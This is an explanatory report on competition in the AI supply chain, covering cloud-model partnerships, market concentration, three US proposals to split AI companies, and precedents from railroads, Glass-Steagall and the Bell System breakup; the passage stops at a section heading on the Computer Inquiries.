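# Separating compute, models and applications in AI: what telecom and electricity history shows

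## The AI stack and the three remedies

An AI chatbot is the last product in a supply chain called the AI stack. Some companies design chips, others fill data centers with those chips and rent them out, others train models on the rented machines, and others build the applications that people use. The stack has four layers: chips, cloud computing (or compute), models and applications.

A few very large companies operate at two or more of these layers, which economists call vertical integration, and also own shares in their competitors. Amazon, for example, rents computers to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, owns part of Anthropic, and offers a competing family of models called Nova. Legislators and scholars fear that these companies will use one layer to keep competitors out of the next, and they have proposed three kinds of remedy.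 Separation would put the layers under different owners, or at least different managers. Access rules would require the owner of one layer to supply its rivals on fair terms. Interoperability rules would let customers combine products from different suppliers and switch between them. Governments have already tried all three on telephone companies and some of them on electricity companies.

### One question, four layers

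*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the layers of the AI stack. It is a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. One of the report's examples is the automated voice assistant of DoorDash, an American food delivery company. A caller might ask the assistant why an order is late.

The assistant is the application. It turns the question into text, adds DoorDash's own instructions, and sends both to a model, Anthropic's Claude. A model is an enormous file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces in response to an input. Developers set the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which FTC staff estimated was equivalent to roughly 112 million novels. Meta lets anyone download Llama's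 weights, but Anthropic does not release Claude's, so DoorDash reaches the model through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers.

Bedrock belongs to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The cloud layer consists of data centers, including the networks that connect the machines and the cooling that keeps them running. Specialized chips in the data centers compute the answer. Many AI chips are graphics processors from Nvidia, which sells them to anyone who can pay, although programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, run only on Nvidia's chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips but don't sell them, so developers have to rent them in the designer's cloud.

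Payments follow the same path. DoorDash pays Amazon, Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. Google may handle a question typed into its search engine without involving another company. Its Gemini model writes the answer, and it owns the search page, the cloud and a line of AI chips.

### Who sits where, and who owns whom

The three largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, now have products at every layer.

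| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | AWS | Nova | Alexa, Rufus shopping chatbot |
| Google | Tensor Processing Units | Google Cloud | Gemini | AI answers in search |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | In-house frontier models | Copilot |

Microsoft was late to the model layer. It relied for years on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In June 2026, Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was building frontier models (the most capable of their time) to compete with OpenAI's.

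OpenAI and Anthropic are nominally independent. To find out how independent they were, the FTC ordered five companies in January 2024 to hand over documents about three partnerships. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer. By the time the FTC published its findings a year later, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

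The developers promised to spend a large part of that money on their investor's own cloud, which FTC staff called circular spending. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. One cloud company noted internally that it was risking little, since it could resell or use any machines its partner didn't pay for. Other terms restricted where the developers could take their business. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. At least one agreement barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

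The cloud companies also saw their partners' confidential finances, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Executives at one cloud company, which the FTC did not identify, described the partnership as a "bridge" until their own model could compete. FTC staff did not judge whether any of this harmed competition. They said that would require documents from both the five companies and their rivals, and they had none from the rivals.

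Many of the terms have changed since. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it. In return, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and made AWS the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI also enlarged its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, Converge Digest reported. Nvidia invested another $30 billion in the same funding round, according to Tom's Hardware, so OpenAI's owners now include a chip designer as well. By the end of July Amazon had paid the full amount and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

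On the day of Amazon's announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's technology was unchanged. The exclusivity lasted about two more months. Under an amended agreement that Microsoft published by late April, the license runs to 2032 but no longer excludes others, and OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud, though they normally still appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's annual filing, that the company recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The two companies negotiated the looser terms themselves, which is some evidence that exclusivity can weaken without a law, though Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier is evidence that it can also return.

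Anthropic's case shows that dependence may have little to do with formal control. A law based only on voting shares would miss nearly all of Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a public sale of shares, its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that carries almost no votes, while a company belonging to the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the stock after the sale and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The cloud companies therefore have almost no formal control, but about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,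 put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, concluded that the hyperscalers' influence had so far been good for competition on balance because it lowered barriers to entry for AI developers. They found limited evidence that it had unduly constrained the developers' choices, but acknowledged that platforms that are open now might close once customers find it hard to leave. They wrote the paper for a Brussels think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input.

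### How concentrated each layer is

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more, so one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

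Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for the whole supply chain as of July 2026. The last column below converts each of his scores into the equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

| Market | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
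| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Packaging joins the two into a working chip, and lithography machines print the circuits. For AI chips, Akimitsu had only the leading firm's share, 86%, but that alone puts the index above 7,300. Further upstream, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking.

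Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the stack. He acknowledges that his figures for that part are also his weakest. The figure for models comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese models with downloadable weights accounted for about two thirds of activity there, and the data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. The cloud figure of 1,410 is based on revenue from all cloud infrastructure, not just AI computing. Meyers and Bourreau thought that the hyperscalers were winning an even larger share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers, so the figure for AI computing alone may well be higher.

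A more basic limitation is that the index measures one market at a time and treats every firm in it as independent, so Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI do not affect it. If Amazon bought Anthropic outright, the score for models would rise only because the share of Nova, Amazon's own model family, would be combined with Anthropic's. The score would not reflect that a leading developer had merged with a supplier of its computing power.

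A high score can also make separation look useful where it is not. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, could do great damage by raising prices or stopping deliveries, but they have no chatbots of their own to favor. Splitting them from their customers would achieve nothing, because they are already separate. Akimitsu adds that US merger law can do little about foreign monopolies, and that governments contest them with export controls and industrial policy. The debate over separation is therefore mainly about cloud and models, where concentration is lower and integration much greater. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI has begun to raise the question of separation for chips as well.

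### Foreclosure and what to do about it

A bottleneck is an input that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate or buy elsewhere. When its owner also competes with the firms that depend on it, the owner may refuse to supply them, supply them badly, or charge them too much. Economists call each of these practices foreclosure. FTC staff raised the possibility that a cloud company that shares in one AI developer's profits might limit the computing available to other developers. An outright refusal would be easy to see, but it would be much harder to prove that the company had made rivals wait longer for the newest chips, particularly when chips are scarce and everyone is waiting.

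A single cloud may not be a bottleneck in this sense, because Anthropic and OpenAI each buy computing from more than one hyperscaler. The three hyperscalers together are harder to avoid, and the remedies differ in how they address this.

**Structural separation** requires the bottleneck and the businesses that depend on it to have different owners. Applied between cloud and models, it would make Google give up either Google Cloud or Gemini, and if it covered partial stakes, Amazon would have to sell its shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Bills to split AI companies take this approach. **Functional separation** is a milder remedy that keeps the same owner but makes the bottleneck a distinct unit with its own management. Favoritism is easier to spot when dealings pass between two organizations instead of happening inside one, but the owner still profits from favoritism.

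An **access mandate** requires the owner of an input to supply it to rivals, usually on regulated terms. The price is hard to set. A price that is too high makes the duty worthless, while one that is too low may lead the owner to stop investing, a risk that telephone companies and their regulators fought over for years. A **neutrality rule** requires the owner to treat similar customers alike, including its own business. The regulator doesn't have to set a price, but the owner can still overcharge rivals by charging its own business the same rate. If Google Cloud charged Gemini and Anthropic the same excessive rate, Anthropic would lose money, while Gemini's payments would stay within Google.

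An **interoperability rule** requires competing systems to work together, or lets customers move their data and work between them. The aim is to make customers less dependent on the bottleneck by giving them alternatives. FTC staff found that the partnerships could make switching clouds more expensive for developers, both through contracts that commit them to one cloud and through technical differences between clouds. A rule about data formats would help only with the technical differences.

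The best-known official case for the strongest of these remedies comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. In 2001 it recommended that governments consider structural separation where a regulated company owns a monopoly, such as a network, and also competes in a market that depends on it. It reasoned that rules of conduct leave the owner with a motive to hinder its rivals, and that a regulator who knows far less about the network must then try to catch every slow repair and inflated bill. Separating ownership removes that motive. The OECD asked governments to weigh this benefit against the costs of the transition and the loss of any savings from integration, rather than recommending separation everywhere.

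### The cost of two margins

Losing one of those savings can cause a breakup to raise prices. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of two monopolies can charge customers more than a single monopoly that does both jobs.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make and sells at a price P = 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold. An integrated monopolist earns Q × (100 − Q). Its profit is greatest when it sells 50 units at a price of 50, earning 2,500.

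Splitting the firm creates a wholesaler, which owns the bottleneck, and a retailer, which is the only seller to the public. If the wholesaler charges w per unit, the retailer earns (100 − Q − w) × Q and does best by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The wholesaler can predict this, so it sets w at 50, which maximizes its own earnings of w × (100 − w)/2. The retailer then sells 25 units at a price of 75. The wholesaler earns 1,250 and the retailer 625, for a total of 1,875, compared with the 2,500 the single firm earned.

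Buyers lose even more, as the value they get from the product beyond what they pay falls from 1,250 to 312.50. This happens because each firm ignores the other's profit when it sets its price. The retailer sells fewer units when it adds its margin, but it doesn't account for the profit the wholesaler loses on each unsold unit. An integrated company bears that loss itself, so it keeps its price down.

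Competition at either level removes the problem. If many retailers compete, they sell at the wholesale price. The wholesaler sets that price at 50, so the public pays 50 as before. If many wholesalers compete, the wholesale price falls to zero (the cost of production) and the lone retailer charges 50. With competition at both levels, the retail price also falls to cost, which would not happen under an integrated monopoly.

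A contract can achieve the same result. Under two-part pricing, the retailer pays a fixed fee and then buys each unit at cost, which is zero here. It therefore charges the public 50 and collects 2,500, from which it pays the fee. Any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 leaves both firms at least as well off as they were with two margins. However, both firms need a reasonable estimate of demand before they sign, and a fee that a large firm can afford may bankrupt a small one whose product fails. Two-part pricing is also hard to reconcile with a neutrality rule, because a single fee for everyone favors the largest buyers.

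In the same example, a wholesaler facing many competing retailers already earns the full 2,500 without owning any of them, so it has little reason to shut them out (foreclosure). Economists skeptical of breakups have made this argument since the middle of the last century. It is a good argument, but it fails in at least two situations. If a regulator caps the wholesale price, the wholesaler cannot collect its monopoly profit there and has reason to collect it downstream by favoring its own retailer. And if a customer might replace the bottleneck, as a model developer could by growing large enough to build its own data centers, the bottleneck's owner may prefer to keep that customer small.

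The double margin is probably a smaller problem for AI than the example implies. Independent developers already pay the cloud companies' margin, so separation would add a new one only for in-house models such as Gemini and Nova. The developers of those models would be very large buyers, and large buyers of computing already have something close to two-part pricing. They commit to a fixed sum in advance for a lower rate. FTC staff found Google advertising about 56% off certain AI machines for a three-year commitment, and some partner discounts were much larger than some public ones. Until such a buyer has used up its commitment, another hour of computing costs it nothing extra, so it has no reason to pass a second margin on to the public.

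## Proposals to split AI companies

A law that splits AI companies has to name two kinds of business and forbid anyone to own both. Three American proposals from 2025 and 2026 name different pairs. Depending on the proposal, Amazon would have to part with its online store, its models or its data centers. One proposal would still let a single company own chips, cloud and models.

### The Sanders bill

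The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) is a bill by Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. Its main purpose is public ownership. According to the *Miami Herald*, Sanders argues that the public should own part of the AI industry because developers built their models from the public's writing, art and online posts. Each large AI company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of its shares.

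Section 4 adds a separation rule. The FTC would have to make every covered company meet five conditions:

1. It conducts no business other than AI.
2. It holds no shares in businesses outside AI and gives them no credit or other financing.
3. No entity engaged in another business holds it.
4. It shares no officer or director with an entity that is not a covered AI company.
5. It takes part in no joint venture with such an entity.

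The bill's rule would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, counting companies under common control as one. Four activities count as AI: running AI data centers, making chips and other equipment for them, developing or selling large models, and researching or building advanced robots. A model is large if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that meet the definition when the bill is enacted would have 90 days to comply, and others would have 90 days from the day they first meet it.

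Because data centers, chips and models all count as AI, one company would be allowed to own all of them. Amazon would have to move its AI data centers, Trainium chips and Nova models out of the company that runs its store, but a single new company could hold all three. It could apparently also take over Amazon's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, since both are AI businesses. The new company would then sell computing to Anthropic, compete with it and own part of it, as Amazon does now, and would have the same motive for foreclosure.

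The bill would change more at the application layer. Microsoft could no longer own both Office and Copilot, and Google would have to separate Gemini from its search engine, so makers of rival chatbots might get a chance to bid for a place in those products. But the separation mainly serves to isolate the AI business for the tax, so that the Treasury receives half of that business instead of, for example, half of all of Amazon. A company would owe the tax at the 90-day deadline even if it had not finished splitting.

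Some of the bill's wording could apply much more broadly than Sanders probably intends. Nvidia might have to give up its video game chips, which don't go into AI data centers. The third condition sets no minimum stake, so it could stop a bank from owning even one share. AWS also stores files and runs ordinary websites, and the bill doesn't make clear whether that work is "related to" AI data centers enough to stay with the rest of AWS.

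The tax would also make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, objects that new share issues would dilute existing shareholders. Suppose the Treasury and private shareholders each hold half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares. For every share it sells, it has to give the Treasury another. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury owns $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion, and the earlier private shareholders $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The earlier shareholders would therefore have good reason to prefer that the company borrow or build a smaller data center.

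The Treasury would meanwhile own half of every large competitor. The bill bars the commission that votes the government's shares from coordinating how the companies compete, but this is a conduct rule and has the weaknesses the OECD saw in such rules.

### The Jayapal framework

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House from Seattle, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's announcement (Swenson, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). The charter is modeled on the ones the government grants to national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, a new agency would approve smaller ones, and all of them would need fresh approval every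 ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal says this would prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. AI companies also could not run search engines or social networks, or own businesses in industries such as retail and banking. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal wrote that this second split would keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses". The framework also bans cross-shareholdings, so Amazon could not keep its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

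At a conference on December 1, an interviewer asked Representative Jayapal whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, as Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Amazon has its headquarters in her district.

Model developers are a harder case. Broadband Breakfast noted that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. If a data center counts as infrastructure even when its owner is the only user, OpenAI and Anthropic could not build their own data centers. They would have to keep renting from the companies the law is meant to restrain, and those companies would no longer have to worry about losing their largest customers. A ban that applied only to companies selling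 computing to others would avoid this problem.

The charter requirement may hinder new companies more than the separation helps them. A startup whose value passed $1 billion would need Congress to approve its charter, and established companies could lobby against approval.

### The Vanderbilt blueprint

The most detailed design, *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), comes from Vanderbilt University's policy center. It would bar companies that offer cloud infrastructure or platform services from owning AI models, AI applications or cloud software services. Infrastructure services are rented servers, storage and networks. Platform services are tools customers use to build and run their own programs on those machines. Software services are finished programs, such as the online version of Microsoft Office. One company could still offer both infrastructure and platform services, because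 Ramzanali considers the boundary between them too blurred to enforce.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that lawmakers should treat the AI stack as they once treated railroads and utilities. They wanted the government to set rules for the whole industry in advance because lawsuits over individual abuses come too late. They pointed out that the hyperscalers supply, invest in and compete with the same firms, and cited complaints that AWS copied products its customers had built on it. They proposed separation together with neutrality and interoperability rules. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, discussed separation in the cloud in 2023 and 2025. The comparison with utilities is open to dispute because most towns had one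 railroad or one electricity network, while AI developers can choose among three large clouds and several small ones.

Ramzanali turned the argument into a sample bill. Companies would have 12 months to separate their cloud and AI businesses, which could not share directors or staff. The bill covers cloud providers of any size and their owners. Amazon would therefore have to sell either AWS or nearly everything it has built on AI. Selling only Nova would not be enough, because Alexa and the Rufus shopping chatbot are AI applications.

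The sample bill is strongest on minority stakes. It presumes control at 25% of a company's stock, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic is well below that. But the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which includes access to competitively sensitive information. The FTC found that cloud companies had seen their partners' confidential finances, so the ban would probably apply to Amazon's stake regardless of its voting power.

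Other wording in the bill could hurt the developers it is meant to help. The bill would bar cloud companies from owning a business that "sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model, with no exception for other companies' models. Taken literally, that would close Bedrock, the Amazon service through which DoorDash uses Claude. Anthropic depends heavily on cloud marketplaces for revenue and would have to sign up its customers there again directly. An exception for independent developers' models would solve the problem.

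The exemption for private clouds is harder to fix. The bill doesn't cover a company that uses its data centers only for itself, so Meta could keep its data centers and models together, as Ramzanali acknowledges. The exemption exists because companies of all sizes run their own computers, and a law against that would be unworkable. But hyperscalers could also use it to comply without supplying computing to competitors. Google could sell its ordinary cloud business, keep its AI chips and data centers for Gemini, and stop renting them to Anthropic. Gemini would then have more computing and its rivals less. A separation law with this exemption needs a rule about existing supply contracts, at least for a few years.

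Some new products will also be hard to place on either side of the boundary. Since December 2026, regulated companies have been able to run Claude in their own data centers on equipment from AWS, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). This equipment serves one customer in that customer's own building, like a private cloud, but a cloud company supplies it.

Ramzanali expects shareholders to lose little. A sale exchanges one asset for another, and some investors have long argued that AWS would be worth more alone, partly because Amazon's competitors hesitate to buy from it. That may be right, but Amazon's directors have known about this argument for years and have not acted on it, either because they value control more than the share price or because they think the parts are worth more together.

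### Six companies under three lines

The table applies each proposal's wording to the main companies. Several entries depend on definitions the drafts leave open, especially in the Jayapal framework.

| Company | Sanders bill | Jayapal framework | Vanderbilt blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Store separates from AI; AI data centers, chips and models may stay together | Chooses cloud or models; sells its Anthropic and OpenAI shares; AI separates from retail | AWS separates; Amazon may keep Nova and its Anthropic shares |
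| Google | Search and advertising separate from AI; chips, AI cloud and Gemini may stay together | Chooses cloud or Gemini; AI separates from search | Google Cloud separates; Gemini may keep private data centers |
| Microsoft | Windows and Office separate from AI; AI cloud and models may stay together | Chooses Azure or models; sells its OpenAI shares | Azure separates from Office, Copilot and in-house models |
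| Meta | Social networks separate from AI; data centers and models may stay together | Chooses data centers or models; AI separates from social networks | No change while its data centers serve only Meta |
| OpenAI | Shareholders with other businesses leave | Cloud and chip companies sell their shares; its own data centers may have to go | Shareholders choose between their clouds and their stakes; private data centers may stay |
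| Anthropic | As for OpenAI | As for OpenAI | As for OpenAI |

None of the three proposals would separate chips from cloud computing. One argument for keeping them together is that a chip company without a cloud would have less data on real workloads. Amazon's *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design* (2026) describes how the company uses such data, from its own workloads and its customers', to design its chips. The proposals would still affect Nvidia, in different ways. Nvidia rents out computing as well as selling chips, so under the Vanderbilt blueprint it would probably have to choose between its rental business and its stake in OpenAI.

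A vertical split also leaves each layer as concentrated as before. At the end of 2024, AWS had 31% of the cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, according to figures Ramzanali cites. A breakup would not immediately change those shares. The newly independent cloud companies could still overcharge Anthropic, though they would no longer gain from weakening it as a rival.

### Khan's six justifications

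Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) draws six reasons for separation laws from the history of American regulation. Khan later chaired the FTC, from 2021 to 2025, and ordered its study of the AI partnerships. Ramzanali considers all six reasons relevant to the cloud, but some apply better than others.

**Conflicts of interest** are the best documented. According to FTC findings reported by Ramzanali, one hyperscaler gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. This does not prove that ownership was the cause, because a supplier might favor its biggest customer in a shortage even without owning part of it. The hyperscalers' catalogs show a clearer pattern. In September 2025, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were directly available only on clouds whose owners had a financial stake in the developer. OpenAI's models have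 since become available on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon bought its stake in OpenAI in the same deal.

**Cross-financing** means using profits from a market a company already dominates to take over another. AWS earned about 60% of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025, so Amazon can afford to run a model business at a loss for a long time. All three proposals would restrict cross-financing, but only the Jayapal and Vanderbilt proposals would stop companies from funding models with cloud profits.

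The **resilience** argument for separation is that losses in one business could bring down another that the public relies on. Airlines, hospitals and banks depend on the large clouds, and a failed investment in AI could weaken a company that runs one. Separation would contain such losses, but it would not address the more common danger of a technical failure at one of the three most widely used clouds.

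**Diversity** was originally an argument about broadcasting. Federal rules once limited American television networks' ownership of the programs they showed, so that independent producers could get on the air. The equivalent in AI would be a wide choice of models. By Akimitsu's figures, models are the least concentrated part of the stack, so the diversity case for urgent action is weak.

**Concentration of power** is a political reason to split AI companies. A company that controls computing, models and the search page may have too much influence over public life even if its prices are low. That argument cannot be settled by measuring market shares and prices, and economists who reject separation as inefficient often don't address it.

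The administrability argument for separation is that a regulator can enforce a ban on ownership more easily than a rule against unfair treatment, because ownership is visible. That is true only if it is clear which products belong to which business. AWS listed 356 products in May 2025 and Microsoft's cloud more than 300, and someone would have to classify them. Ramzanali's proposal would give a federal standards agency six months to describe the common categories, but the duty to separate would not depend on the agency's answer, so companies could not delay by disputing the list.

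### Coal and the railroads

Congress first tried a rule of this kind on the railroads. In the coalfields of Pennsylvania, railroads owned many of the mines and also carried coal for competing mines. Equal freight rates did not protect the independent mines, because the freight charges a railroad's own mine paid went back to its owner. The Hepburn Act of 1906 went further and forbade railroads to carry across state lines any goods they had produced, owned or held any interest in. This provision, which lawyers called the commodities clause, exempted timber, as well as supplies for the railroads' own use.

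The railroads soon found ways around it. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company did not give a railroad an "interest" in that company's coal. A railroad could also carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal in good faith before loading it. That same year the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad set up a coal company, offered the shares to its own shareholders, and contracted to sell the company coal at the mine for 65% of the New York price. The Court struck down the contract in 1915 because the coal company was not really independent, and in 1920 it ordered the breakup of the Reading company's railroad and coal business. But in 1936 it allowed a parent company, U.S. Steel, to own both a railroad and the producers whose goods the railroad carried.

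The AI proposals would block most of these routes. The Jayapal framework bans cross-shareholdings, the Sanders bill forbids a parent with other businesses, and the Vanderbilt bill covers parents and influential minority shareholders. The Lackawanna's method would be harder to stop. Companies usually break up by giving their shareholders stock in the new firm, so Amazon and an independent AWS would start with the same owners. The split would change little if AWS then sold Amazon computing on special terms under a long contract. The Vanderbilt bill addresses this with a separate neutrality rule, so even with its strict ownership ban, it needs a regulator who can compare contracts.

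### Banks and Glass-Steagall

Jayapal's other precedent is banking. The Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell new shares and bonds. Many in Congress believed that before the crash of 1929, banks had sold bad securities to their depositors to get rid of bad loans. The banks had a year to separate from their securities affiliates, about four times as long as the Sanders bill allows. J.P. Morgan remained a commercial bank, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

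The evidence for separating commercial from investment banking was weaker than Congress assumed when it required the split. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994), by the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan, found that securities sold by commercial banks' affiliates in the 1920s defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment banks. Investors apparently knew about the conflict of interest, so the banks had to offer them safer securities. An AI developer choosing a cloud provider is also an informed buyer, but it cannot easily see whether the provider gave its own model the new chips first.

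Regulators also weakened Glass-Steagall by how they interpreted its terms. The law barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate earning up to 5% of its revenue from the restricted business was not principally engaged in it. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996, and Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in 1999. A framework that has yet to define "AI company" would give a future regulator even more freedom to interpret it narrowly.

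The bank charter is in some ways a closer model for the Sanders bill. Since 1863, national charters have confined banks to banking, which keeps them apart from ordinary commerce. The bill would similarly separate AI from other lines of business. Jayapal's proposal to split infrastructure from systems would instead divide the AI industry itself, as Glass-Steagall divided the financial industry.

### Prospects in Congress

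None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The published text of the Sanders bill has blanks where its number and committee should be. Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill, and the Vanderbilt text is a model for legislators to copy. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

The Associated Press reported that Democrats will retake Congress in January, which should at least make hearings easier to get. But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Tax measures can sometimes pass with a simple majority, so Sanders's tax might have an easier route than his separation rule. Senate procedure would probably keep the separation rule out of such a measure because its effect on the budget is incidental.

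Proposals with support from both parties have been much more modest. DLA Piper's *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a law firm's analysis of a House draft from June 2026, lists bipartisan provisions on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centers, none of which would change what companies may own.

Jayapal introduced a similar bill in 2021, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have barred the largest online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. It had sponsors from both parties, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it. Congress did not pass it, although Democrats held the White House and both chambers at the time.

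## The breakup of the Bell telephone system

The breakup of the Bell System, the largest corporate breakup in American history, came from a lawsuit rather than a new law. Until 1984 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned the Bell System, a group of companies. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Bell's local companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service, and its Long Lines division about 85% of long-distance service. Its subsidiary Western Electric made 82% of the country's telephone equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. In 1974 the group employed a million people.

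The local lines were the bottleneck. A competing long-distance carrier could not reach customers without them, and a telephone that the local company refused to connect was useless. Regulators also kept local rates low, which gave AT&T a reason to shut competitors out of long distance and equipment and seek its profit there.

### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the Justice Department tried to split up the Bell system by making AT&T give up Western Electric, which would then become three competing manufacturers. The Defense Department objected because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications, which kept it from selling computing. AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing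 two years earlier, though for a fee. A House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) tested whether the free patents helped other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted citations. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents an estimated 17% more often than they would have without the decree. That amounts to roughly 940 extra citations if the effect was the same for all the licensed patents. Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase.

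The decree left out General Electric and two other companies that already had licensing agreements with Bell. These companies did not start citing Bell patents more often, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technologies probably does not explain the increase.

The gains came only outside telephone equipment. A manufacturer could now use Bell's inventions to make a better telephone, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. The study is strong evidence about free licensing, because the decree did not change who owned what. Bell's control of the customers is the most likely reason telephone equipment did not benefit, but the study's evidence for this is weaker because that industry also differed from others in other ways.

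AT&T shared some of Bell's technology before the decree. It began licensing its transistor patents in 1952 and held symposia to teach other companies how to use them. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor then spread dramatically. But the government's lawsuit was pending at the time, so AT&T had an incentive to appear generous.

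### The Computer Inquiries

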